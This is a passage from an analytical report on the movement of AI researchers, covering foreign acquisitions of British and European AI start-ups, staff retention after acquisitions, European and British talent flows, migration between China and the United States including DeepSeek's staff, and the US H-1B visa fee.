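| SwiftKey, London (phone keyboards) | 2016 | Microsoft, United States | About $250m | Continued work on the keyboard at Microsoft |
| Magic Pony, London (image and video enhancement) | 2016 | Twitter, United States | Up to $150m | Joined Twitter's machine-learning group |
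| Maluuba, Canada (language understanding) | 2017 | Microsoft, United States | Undisclosed | Became Microsoft's research lab in Montreal |
| Element AI, Montreal (AI for businesses) | 2020 | ServiceNow, United States | About $230m | ServiceNow kept the researchers and cut many other jobs |
| Five, Britain (self-driving software) | 2022 | Bosch, Germany | Undisclosed | Joined Bosch's automated-driving business |
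| InstaDeep, London, founded in Tunis (AI for biology and industry) | 2023 | BioNTech, Germany | £362m, plus up to £200m later | Became a subsidiary based in London |
| Graphcore, Bristol (AI chips) | 2024 | SoftBank, Japan | Undisclosed; about $600m reported | Kept its name and its Bristol headquarters |

None of these companies was a frontier lab when it was sold, so the table can't show how much frontier capability countries lost through the sales. But in most cases the buyer kept the technical staff, at least at first, and often left them in the same city. Non-American buyers did this too. A sale to SoftBank or BioNTech still moves control abroad, though not to the United States, which already owns most of the leading labs.

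### Why founders and investors sell

Element AI had raised about $257 million and Graphcore about $700 million, so each seems to have sold for less than investors had put in. These sales were closer to rescues than to the loss of a thriving national company. A government that blocked either sale would have had to find another buyer or pay the company's bills itself.

Founders who have enough money may still sell because they need more compute. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton, "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" Hinton found that attractive. DeepMind gave a similar reason for selling. The CMA heard that the Inflection deal let the team continue its work on consumer AI with Microsoft's financial resources.

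High pay elsewhere makes it harder for a lab to stay independent. According to The Decoder, Wired reported that Meta was offering leading researchers up to $300 million over four years, though Meta's technology chief said that only a small number of leaders got very high offers and that these weren't simple cash bonuses. Even a rich start-up can struggle to keep its researchers. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 it had lost several leading researchers, including Andrew Tulloch, who went to Meta.

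Investors have their own reason to sell. A venture capital fund typically promises to return its backers' money in about ten years, so it needs an exit, a way to turn its shares into cash. It can sell them on a stock exchange after the company lists, or to a firm that buys the company. Engine's *Exits, Investments and the Start Up Experience* (2023) points out that many companies cannot list. Engine lobbies for start-ups and opposes limits on acquisitions, but this claim is hardly controversial. If a government blocks sales to foreigners without creating other exits, some investors will put their money elsewhere.

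Founders and investors don't always gain equally from a sale. Suppose investors put $100 million into a start-up for half of its shares, with a right to get that money back first. If a buyer pays $120 million, the investors get $100 million and the founders and staff get $20 million. A buyer who mainly wants the team may therefore prefer to pay less for the company and offer more in salaries and stock. In a licence-and-hire deal, the hiring firm pays a fee to the start-up, which can use it to repay investors, and separately pays the people who move.

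### Do bought teams stay?

The best evidence on this comes from American start-ups in general. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census records to follow about 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011. It compared them with 1.6 million ordinary hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, and matched individuals by earnings, age and sex so that it compared similar workers.

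In the first full year after the purchase, 34% of acquired employees left, compared with 12% of regular hires. In a team of 50, that would be 17 departures instead of six. The gap narrowed in later years, as you would expect if the people who disliked their new employer left quickly.

Kim's explanation is that regular hires choose their employer, while most acquired employees learn about the sale after others have agreed to it. Consistent with this, acquired employees left more often if their old company was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, but regular hires with the same mismatch did not. Kim measured how entrepreneurial a company was by how often its former employees had joined other young firms.

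The records don't distinguish people who resigned from people the buyer dismissed. Kim included only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, which should exclude most immediate redundancies. He found that acquired employees who left were not much more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. His main results leave out founders and the earliest employees, but including them didn't change the conclusion.

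A second study, *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022), suggests that buyers tend to lose the people they would most want to keep. It used more than 30 million résumés and, like the first study, found that acquired employees left more often than similar direct hires. The difference was larger for senior staff and employees with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in critical roles, including technical ones.

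Buyers can reduce these losses. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), the published version of the study, found a smaller gap where the founders stayed together, where employees had been at the start-up longer, and where the buyer kept it as a separate unit. DeepMind's founders stayed together and the lab remained a separate unit for its first few years under Google. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) adds that forced relocation affects whether people stay. A buyer who wants to keep a foreign team therefore has a commercial reason to leave it where it is, whatever the buyer has promised the government.

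If people stay longer at an employer they chose, those who move in a licence-and-hire deal should stay longer than those whose company is sold, because each accepts a job offer. Suleyman also has a financial reason to stay at Microsoft, since his stock vests over ten years. But the Zurich researchers chose OpenAI and left within months, so choice may have little effect when rivals offer enormous sums. Kim's data end in 2011, before AI researchers were getting offers like these.

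Employees who leave after an acquisition can benefit the home country, even though the buyer loses them. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) found that acquisition substantially increased the rate at which employees started new companies, possibly because the new owner had little interest in their ideas. If they start those companies at home, the country can regain some of the ownership it lost in the sale.

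## Are Britain and Europe still losing AI researchers?

Europe still loses a large share of its best AI graduates, but by 2025 its net loss of researchers was small, and Britain was gaining slightly more than it lost. Two well-known sources seem to disagree about this. The Carnegie Endowment reported in September 2026 that Europe keeps only 60% of the elite researchers it educates. *Talent in, Talent out* (April 2026), from the Berlin think tank Interface, described Germany and the Netherlands as Europe's emerging hubs for frontier AI talent. In Interface's data, the number of German AI researchers and engineers grew by 65%.

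The two organisations counted different groups of people. Much of the German growth probably came from people already in Germany who changed their work or how they described it.

### What the 60% retention rate covers

Carnegie's 60% figure for NeurIPS authors is below the rates for the United States (89%), South Korea (77%) and China (69%). But it reflects moves made over whole careers, so it can stay low for years after departures slow.

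If Carnegie treats Europe as one region, it counts a German who moves to Paris, or perhaps London, as retained. Individual countries would then probably keep fewer than 60% of their own graduates.

The retention rate also leaves out arrivals. Carnegie found that Europe had become a slightly more attractive place for elite researchers to work since 2022, so arrivals may have risen.

ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped off Carnegie's list of top institutions in 2025, but this is weak evidence that researchers are leaving them. The conference has grown so much that either university could have published more than before and still been overtaken. Asian universities rose quickly over the same period. KAIST in South Korea climbed twelve places to third, and two Singaporean universities entered the top twenty.

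### How Interface counted 17,000 researchers in Germany

Interface used data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public professional profiles and job adverts. It identified about 1.6 million AI workers worldwide, and a language model sorted their profiles into three tiers. Tier 0 covers people in non-technical or related roles, and Tier 1 covers software developers and data scientists. Tier 2, which Interface calls "AI researchers and engineers", covers people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

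The word "apply" makes Tier 2 very broad. It includes both an engineer who adapts an existing model to read an insurer's claim forms and someone who designs new models. Interface put more than 17,000 people in Germany in this tier. That is two-thirds the number of NeurIPS 2025 authors worldwide, although researchers based in Germany led only 210 of the conference's papers.

Interface compared a snapshot from April 2024 with one from September 2025, so its growth rates for individual countries cover 17 months. Science|Business, a research policy news service, published these rates but wrongly described them as growth in 2025 over the previous year. Germany's 65% works out at about 42% a year, which is still remarkable.

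### Did people move, or did their job titles change?

If immigration caused this growth, other records should show the arrivals. Stanford HAI publishes migration figures from Zeki Data, a firm that identifies AI authors and inventors from their papers, datasets and models. The figures appear to be monthly averages, so the table shows them multiplied by twelve.

| Country | Change in AI researchers and engineers, April 2024 to September 2025 (Interface) | Net migration of AI authors and inventors, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
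|---|---|---|
| Italy | +117% | 0 people |
| Netherlands | +87% | −22 |
| Germany | +65% | −29 |
| Spain | +38% | +31 |
| Sweden | +28% | −7 |
| France | −45% | +1 |

The two columns hardly match. Zeki misses engineers who publish nothing, and it may record a move only when the person's next paper appears. LinkedIn's figures cover a wider group, but they don't show a large influx either. According to Stanford HAI, Germany had a net gain of 0.17 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. If LinkedIn has 20 million members there, that is 340 people, while Interface's figures imply an increase of about 6,700.

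Most of the additional researchers and engineers were therefore probably in Germany already. Some will have been new graduates, for whom there were new jobs because the number of German AI start-ups grew by 36% in 2025, according to Interface. Others may have been among the country's software and data specialists. Interface counted more than 75,000 people in that tier in 2025, and if one in twelve had moved up to Tier 2, that would explain the whole increase. For example, a data scientist who began working with language models in 2024 and became an "AI engineer" would count as having moved up. Such moves may well reflect a real gain in skill, but they are not evidence that Germany has stopped losing researchers.

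Classification errors may also explain some of the growth. When Interface tested its sorting method on 100 profiles that people had classified by hand, the method got 80 right. Interface argues that totals for whole countries are more reliable than individual classifications. But Tier 2 is much smaller than the tier below it, so errors won't necessarily cancel out. Wrongly promoting only 5% of Germany's 75,000 software and data specialists would add 3,750 people to Tier 2, more than a fifth of its reported size. Such errors would create false growth only if they increased over time, which may have happened because people were quickly adding AI terms to their profiles in these months.

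Interface credits some of Europe's growth to education, because the share of Germany's AI workers with a German degree rose from 46% to 49.8%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Interface's separate case study of Germany, which found that 38% of AI workers in Berlin and under a quarter in North Rhine-Westphalia had trained abroad. If only half of the national workforce had trained in Germany, the foreign-trained share would be higher nationally than in Berlin, even though Berlin attracts many foreigners. Many profiles may not list a degree, in which case the German-trained share could have risen simply because more people filled in their education.

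The French figure is even less believable as a measure of departures. Interface supports it with visa data showing that France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025, and 15.9% fewer to salaried workers. But a 16% fall in new arrivals can't remove 45% of an existing workforce in 17 months. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), which also uses career data, found that France was keeping its position as a destination. Catherine Schneider, one of the Interface researchers, told Science|Business that French companies were hiring less and that some start-ups might have left for America, but both could be true without France losing nearly half its researchers. Science|Business warned that some of the changes might come from the method, so the rises in Germany and Italy may be unreliable too.

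### Has the flow to America reversed?

Interface also reports that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the reverse. According to Science|Business, Revelio's finding was about tech workers in general, and Europe's advantage was very small. Moves had fallen in both directions, but moves to the United States had fallen more, so Europe's position improved mainly because fewer people left.

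BCG estimated that the number of people with AI skills who moved between countries fell by 12% in 2025, to about 315,000. The number with doctorates who moved fell by 19%, and continental Europe gained ground on the English-speaking countries as a destination for them.

In Zeki's data, the nine continental European countries covered lost a net 11 people in 2025, out of about 130,000. Even when arrivals and departures are this close, a region can lose expertise if experienced people leave and beginners replace them. Euronews (2026) reported in January that Europe still had a substantial net outflow of senior AI professionals. This may be why Carnegie's data on elite researchers looks worse than the headcounts.

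### Britain's arrivals, departures and employers

Estimates of Britain's AI workforce differ by a factor of four. Interface counts about 145,000 workers, the third-highest total in the world (Euronews, 2026), but includes non-technical staff. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found 86,139 AI jobs, a third more than the year before. Relabelling affects that figure, because 165 large firms entered the study partly because they described their products differently. Tech Nation, which supports start-ups, counts 56,000 AI workers and more than 10,000 researchers (IT Brief UK, *UK tech sector valued at GBP £1.6 trillion, report finds*, 2026). Zeki finds 34,370 authors and inventors.

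More AI workers seem to arrive in Britain than leave. Zeki recorded a net gain of 62 authors and inventors in 2025, the largest of any European country it covers. LinkedIn's figures show a net gain of 1.04 AI workers per 10,000 members, about six times Germany's rate and not far below America's 1.22. But BCG found that Britain's share of the world's mobile talent had fallen year after year, and that the United Arab Emirates might soon overtake it as the second most popular destination for AI workers. These findings are compatible because Britain can gain people overall while attracting a smaller share of those who move.

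The evidence on universities covers all subjects, not just AI. Roughly a third of academics at British universities are foreign nationals. Sahin (2026), in *Brexit has not been as bad for the UK’s EU staff retention*, found that the number of academics from the EU had largely held firm, although many people had expected Brexit to drive them away. Applications for British jobs from people in the United States rose by 24%, according to Times Higher Education's *UK job applications from US-based staff rise by a quarter*, but this figure doesn't show how many people moved.

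Keeping these arrivals is harder. The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government, found that foreign-born researchers were significantly more likely to leave than other skilled workers between 2014 and 2024. It attributed this to insecure contracts and opportunities elsewhere (Times Higher Education, *Researchers ‘much more likely to leave UK’ than other professions*, 2026).

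It's difficult to say how many of Britain's AI staff come from abroad, because a first degree from a British university is weak evidence that someone is British. Interface notes that 18% of bachelor's students in Britain are international, compared with 4% in the United States. International students who go home after graduating also make Britain look worse at keeping its own researchers than it is.

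The share of AI researchers employed by foreign-owned labs is also uncertain, because the available figures count companies rather than employees. The Data City's *3 key facts* found that 77% of AI companies in Britain were British-owned and 7% American-owned. Among large AI companies, 30% were American-owned and 28% British-owned. If a city had nine British start-ups with five staff each and one American lab with 405, the American lab would employ 90% of the city's AI staff even though 90% of its AI companies were British.

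The government's study suggests that foreign employers are growing quickly. The largest increases in estimated AI jobs and revenue in 2024 came from Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta, all American-owned. Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the fastest percentage growth in jobs. Almost everyone in Britain who trains frontier models probably works for a foreign employer, since no British-owned lab is near the frontier. Britain may therefore have stopped losing researchers to America while more of its researchers work for American companies at home.

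### Why researchers leave Europe

In May 2025, Lang, Zhukov and colleagues asked 40 senior recruiters for the main reason AI workers in other countries sought to move to the United States, and pay was the most common answer (*Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?*, 2025).

| Main reason | Share of recruiters |
|---|---|
| Pay | 53% |
| Career growth, including starting a company and access to frontier research | 30% |
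| Visas and permanent residency | 10% |
| Quality of life and culture | 8% |

The sample was small, and recruiters may overestimate the importance of pay because they negotiate it. They were also describing AI workers from everywhere, not only Europeans. But salary data support the recruiters' view. Lang and colleagues put average salaries for technical AI jobs at about $267,000 at five leading American companies and $134,000 at five non-American ones. The figure for Mistral was about $127,000. These figures exclude shares and bonuses, which probably widen the gap.

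But those averages compare pay by employer, not by location. A researcher in Zurich or London can work for an American lab without emigrating, and may earn far more than at a European company. High American pay can therefore draw researchers away from European-owned labs even if they stay in Europe.

The pay gap is smaller in universities. After adjusting for the cost of living, Lang and colleagues found almost no gap for postdoctoral researchers, who earned $73,000 at leading American universities and $70,000 at leading foreign ones. Associate professors earned $161,000 at the American universities and $129,000 at the foreign ones. The foreign average depends heavily on ETH Zurich, which paid about $232,000, more than any of the American universities. Without ETH Zurich, it falls to about $104,000. So a European who moves to an American university straight after a doctorate is probably not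 going for the salary.

Career prospects may explain more of those early moves. *Is America's loss really Europe's gain?* (Candelon, Cavin and Zuluaga Martínez, 2025) points out that AI start-ups in the EU received a tenth as much venture capital as American ones between 2019 and 2024. Nearly a third of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion moved abroad, usually to the United States. Their employees may have had to choose between moving and finding another job.

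The recruiters' survey doesn't list compute separately, because access to frontier research falls under career growth. But Lang and colleagues put installed data-centre capacity at 40 gigawatts in the United States and 8 in the EU. A researcher who wants to train a very large model has far fewer possible employers in Europe.

American politics has made leaving Europe less attractive, but by mid-2025 the effect was small. Two-thirds of the recruiters said that AI workers abroad often or sometimes cited American policies as a reason they were less willing to move to America. But recruiters reported that over three months, America's ability to attract foreign AI workers fell by only 1% and its ability to keep them fell by 3%. The survey came before the Trump administration added a $100,000 fee to skilled-worker visas in September 2025. Schneider told Science|Business that she had since spoken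 to tech workers in America who wanted transfers to their employers' European offices, which would bring them to Europe but not to European companies.

### What if Europeans in America came home?

Candelon and colleagues argue that Europe can't catch up just by bringing its expatriates back. They say the United States has about 60% of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers, and that a fifth of those come from continental Europe. They estimate that even "an exodus of historical proportions" would close only half the gap between the American and EU shares.

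The figures don't include the EU's current share, but it can be calculated from them. The US has 60% of the 2,000 people, or 1,200, and a fifth of those is 240, or 12% of the world total. If all 240 returned to the EU, the American share would fall by 12 percentage points and the EU's would rise by 12, narrowing the gap by 24 points. For that to be half the gap, the gap must be 48 points, which puts the EU's current share at 12%.

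That seems plausible, and the result isn't very sensitive to it. A complete return would close 44% of the gap if the EU share were 5%, and 60% if it were 20%. "About half" is a reasonable estimate, but only if every European returns. If a quarter of them did, which would still be extraordinary, the gap would shrink by about an eighth. Some would also go home to Switzerland or Norway, which are outside the EU.

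If the EU has 12% of the top 2,000 researchers, it has 240, and that number would double if everyone who left came back. A government that wants one competitive lab needs to persuade only a few dozen suitable people to join it, and doesn't have to match America's total.

Few researchers who return to Europe are likely to come from the leading American start-ups. Candelon and colleagues found that less than 1% of AI specialists at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had taken their first degree in the EU. They include some important people, such as Jakub Pachocki, who studied at the University of Warsaw and became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024.

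Most foreigners in technical jobs at the leading American labs come from China or India, so Candelon and colleagues advise the EU to recruit in those countries as well. There are early signs that more AI workers are coming from India. Interface found that between its two snapshots, the Indian-trained share of AI workers rose from 7.7% to 8.3% across the EU and from 21.9% to 29.8% in Ireland. The Chinese-trained share fell in every major destination it covered, including France, from 6.2% to 4.5%.

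## What has movement between China and the United States done to each?

The share of Chinese-trained AI workers abroad is falling, probably in part because far more Chinese graduates now build their careers in China. In 2019, most elite researchers with a Chinese first degree worked or studied in the United States, but by 2025 more than two-thirds were in China.

### Where Chinese graduates have gone since 2019

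| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of these, share in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Of these, share in the United States | 56% | about 35–38% | about 21–25% |

The 2019 figures come from MacroPolo's survey, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang, and the first two rows for later years come from the Carnegie Endowment. The American shares for 2022 and 2025 are estimates based on the proportion of researchers at American institutions who had a Chinese first degree. That proportion was 38% in 2022, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. For 2025, The Economist's count gives about 35%, while Carnegie reports a rise of 4 points since 2022, which would make it about 42%.

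The share of Chinese graduates who were in the United States fell by more than half, but their number there almost certainly rose. NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors also quadrupled, the number of Chinese-origin authors grew about threefold in the United States and about fifteenfold in China.

Researchers leaving the United States can explain very little of China's growth. Even if every Chinese-origin author who was in the United States in 2019 had returned to China, they would make up only a tenth of the Chinese-origin authors there in 2025. Most of the others either never left China or came back before publishing at NeurIPS. The retention rate doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

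Carnegie suggests that Chinese graduates stay in China because its AI industry offers them more jobs and because American visas have become harder to get. The pandemic probably contributed too. China's retention rate rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by 12 in the next three years. In early 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China restricted arrivals soon afterwards. A student who gave up on an American doctorate that year and started one in Beijing could easily be a NeurIPS author in 2025. If the pandemic was a major cause, the rise should slow as later classes replace the one that started in 2020.

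Some of the rise may have occurred without anyone moving. Suppose America and China each have 500 strong Chinese-origin researchers. If all of those in America publish at NeurIPS but only 300 of those in China do, a survey of NeurIPS authors would put China's retention rate at 37.5%. If the other 200 start publishing at NeurIPS, the rate rises to 50%. Chinese universities reward papers at top conferences, so this has probably happened to some extent.

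### What happened to 100 researchers who were in America in 2019

MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each worked in 2025 and found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three in other countries.

That is a loss of about 2.3% a year. In a sample this small, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who went to America for a doctorate stayed long term, so the result shows no clear change.

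This is surprising given what happened in those six years. Chinese students faced long delays in renewing visas, and American prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Engineers said customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices.

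Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. More than half of the company employees worked for seven big technology firms, including Google and Nvidia. Three of the 87 had started companies in the United States. Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that it was hard to imagine any theft of secrets matching that contribution.

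The follow-up can't show whether more recent arrivals will stay. Everyone in it had come to the United States by 2019, when China had few frontier labs to go back to. Some had probably bought homes or become permanent residents by the time the political climate worsened. A doctoral student who arrived in 2023 has fewer such ties and better options in China. The follow-up also ended in 2025, too early to show the full effect of that year's changes to visas and research funding.

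### Yang Zhilin and the other returnees

The ten who went back to China did unusually well. Two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at big technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, was a lead author of Transformer-XL during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. The method lets a language model store information from one stretch of text and use it in the next. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. Its Kimi chatbot first became known for handling very long documents. By late 2025 the company had raised more than a billion dollars, and a year later its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the world.

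Yang's departure was a bigger loss to America than that of an average member of the group of 100 researchers, because Yang could choose a research direction, raise money and persuade others to join a lab. A lab needs only a few people with these abilities, and a few returnees who have them can give work to hundreds of researchers who never left China.

Returnees are easy to overestimate, though, because a founder gets public credit for a model, while someone who stayed at Google and made an equally important contribution to Gemini is one name among many. Returnees may also rise faster because China has had fewer people with experience at leading labs. Ten people are too few to show that the best researchers are the most likely to leave.

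The United States still gets some benefit from Yang's work, because many American start-ups build products on Kimi and other Chinese open models. If Yang had founded Moonshot in California, the United States would also have had the jobs and control of the company. But China would still have had DeepSeek, Z.ai and dozens of other model developers.

### Who built DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a Chinese lab that grew without many returnees. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the 223 people named on the company's first five research papers.

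They looked up each of the 223 names in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work that builds a profile of each author from their papers. They found 211, and 201 of those profiles listed at least one institution. A program then ordered each person's institutions by year and country. Of these 201 people, 111 (55%) had every listed institution in China. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for only a year.

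The Hoover Institution (2026) updated the study with DeepSeek's next two papers, bringing the total to 356 people. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, nearly the same share as before. The number with an American affiliation rose to 80.

This fits what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said about his hiring. He described his team as mostly recent graduates of top universities, along with some doctoral students, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*.

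Some of the individual careers look wrong, however. OpenAlex matches papers to authors, which is difficult because many Chinese researchers share a name when it is written in the Latin alphabet. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It describes Liang as having moved back and forth between China and America, although he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou. It also credits Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where a climate scientist of the same name, probably a different person, has long been a professor.

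Published biographies suggest the same problem. Zegart and Johnston's record for Daya Guo, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, includes Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York and Microsoft's research lab in Britain. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, a blog post based on researchers' own web pages, lists both his degrees as from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, with a doctorate run jointly with Microsoft's Beijing lab. OpenAlex may have confused Guo with another person, and Microsoft's Beijing lab with its British one.

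The records also changed between the two editions. Both count 31 people who appeared on every paper. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, so these should be the same people. The 2025 edition lists 14 of them with purely Chinese careers, but the 2026 edition lists only ten. It's unlikely that four people gained foreign affiliations in a year while working on DeepSeek's models. OpenAlex probably revised their profiles, or the 2026 edition matched the names differently.

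Mistakenly combining two people's records usually adds countries to a career, so this kind of error makes DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The Hoover Institution treats the average of 4,108 citations among the 80 people with American ties as a sign that they are the most accomplished group. But a profile that combines several people's work will tend to have more citations as well as more countries, so these errors could also inflate that average.

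Missing records could make the result too high or too low. OpenAlex's data on where people have worked or studied comes from their papers, so it would miss someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing. It also had no institution for 85 of the 356 people. The share with purely Chinese careers would be 41% if none of those 85 had spent their whole careers in China, and 65% if all of them had. The higher end seems more likely, because the people with missing records in the 2025 study had published very little and were probably junior.

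An author list doesn't show how much each person contributed. DeepSeek credited 197 people on its V3 paper, of whom 30 were data annotators and 17 worked in business or compliance. It named only 18 core contributors to R1. A hand-checked analysis of those 18 would be better evidence of who made the technical advances than an automatic search for all 356 authors.

The DeepSeek data are also a poor guide to whether America keeps its researchers. Zegart and Johnston conclude that people who train in the United States "are not retained", and the 2026 update found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. But everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay, and a company in Hangzhou hires 50 of the 100 who return. A study of that company's staff would find that everyone who had trained in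 America had returned, even though 90% of the original 1,000 had stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in America and tracking where they went.

DeepSeek is good evidence that a Chinese lab can build strong models with a mostly home-trained staff. But that staff could still learn from America. An American company trained researchers inside China, as Guo's doctorate shows, and everyone at DeepSeek could read the papers that American labs published.

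### How Chinese companies recruit in America

Chinese companies also try to recruit people who work or study in the United States. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor and had a recruiting booth. Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou also had booths, hoping to persuade Chinese graduates to come home.

Chinese companies have also hired senior people. Nikkei Asia reported that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. He earned his doctorate at Princeton, where he worked on ReAct, an early method for getting language models to combine reasoning with actions such as web searches. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, to lead basic research in its AI division, Seed. Such hires can bring experience of running very large training projects,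 which is hard to learn from published papers. But two well-known cases can't show how common these moves are.

Researchers who join a Chinese company don't always move to China. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle. A researcher it hires there works for a Chinese owner but still counts towards America's workforce, just as Google DeepMind's London staff count towards Britain's.

Students told Nikkei Asia that politics and opportunity both affected their plans. One at Princeton was considering ByteDance because China now offered frontier work too. The student had also heard a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as those in America, which would make a Chinese employer more attractive. A doctoral student in Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around them went back to China and the rest stayed in America. That share is much higher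 than Sheehan and Zhuang found, but it is one student's impression of a younger group.

### Why China's gains are mostly Chinese

China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. Over the past two years it has created a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that it still struggled to attract foreigners. Carnegie's 2025 survey included at most about 200 researchers in China with a foreign first degree, out of more than 4,000.

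The survey is more useful as a baseline for China's new K visa than as a test of it, because researchers submitted their NeurIPS papers in May 2025 and the visa took effect that October. Future surveys may show more arrivals.

Language is probably one obstacle for foreign researchers considering jobs in China. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese researchers can now do frontier work without moving across the world and working in a second language. A Brazilian or German who takes a job in Beijing would have to do both, while many American and European labs work in English, the language of AI conferences.

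China has enough graduates of its own to fill its labs without foreigners for now. It would still benefit from recruiting abroad, because a country that hires only its own graduates misses most of the rare people who can start a new line of research. The United States relies on foreigners for most of its elite researchers, so it would lose more if immigration fell.

### What the 89% fall in the AI Index measures

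Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone.

In the full chapter, Stanford HAI measured migration by net flow (arrivals minus departures), averaged over 12 months. For the United States, it peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, the annual gain dropped from about 3,900 researchers to about 310, in a country with a total of about 220,000.

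Net flow can fall much more than arrivals do. Suppose 400 researchers arrive each month and 75 leave, for a net gain of 325. If arrivals fall to 300 and departures rise to 274, the net gain drops by 92%, to 26, although arrivals have fallen by only a quarter. The published figures don't separate arrivals from departures, so they can't show whether America has become less attractive to newcomers or worse at keeping people.

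The most recent year may also look worse than it was. According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI used online career profiles collected by Zeki, and people often update these late. Until they do, Zeki assumes they still live at their last known location. Missing updates reduce both recorded arrivals and recorded departures, which pulls the difference towards zero. Averaging over 12 months smooths the series but can't add unrecorded moves. Even so, the decline since 2022 seems too large and too long for late updates to fully explain it.

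We also can't learn much about China from this figure. Zeki's 658,000 researchers are all outside China, which isn't among the 21 countries it covers. A researcher who moves from Boston to Beijing therefore drops out of the data. The fall could come mostly from Indians, Canadians and Europeans, so we can't use it to show that Chinese researchers have stopped coming or started going home.

### The H-1B fee and student visas

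The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new one. Twenty states sued, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). The administration asked an appeals court to put his ruling on hold, but the court refused on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). It found that the administration hadn't shown it was likely to prove its legal authority to charge the fee (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*).

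Trump has extended his order despite the ruling (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026), so the fee could return if the government wins in court. The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a new fee of $103,265. It is using the normal procedure this time, with public comments due by 24 September 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). That deals with the objection that Trump skipped public consultation, but the department may still have to convince a court that it has the authority to charge so much.

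A fee of this size would matter less to a leading lab than to a start-up. Over the three years that an H-1B usually lasts at first, $100,000 adds about 12% to the cost of someone earning $267,000 a year, the average salary for technical AI jobs at five leading American companies. For a start-up that pays $120,000, it adds 28%.

Most Chinese researchers, though, come to America as students and look for work after they graduate. Government guidance in October 2025 exempted people already in the country who switched from a student visa, so the original fee mainly affected people hired directly from abroad. Limits on student visas are therefore a bigger threat than the fee to America's supply of Chinese researchers.

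Those limits began before the H-1B fee. In 2018 the first Trump administration began restricting visas for some Chinese students and discussed banning all Chinese students. In June 2020 it barred certain graduate students and researchers whom it linked to China's military. In 2025 the second Trump administration began revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government. These policies may also discourage people they don't formally apply to. A student choosing between doctoral programmes has to consider whether a visa will last five years and whether a trip home might prevent them from returning.

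### Are AI researchers leaving with other scientists?

Cuts to federal research funding have pushed some scientists out of America, but most of the evidence is about fields other than AI. The Associated Press's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026) reports that physics PhD graduates left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. Early-career biomedical scientists surveyed in March 2025 were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay than they remembered being six months earlier. A coalition that lobbies for federal research funding found that more than half of states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes.

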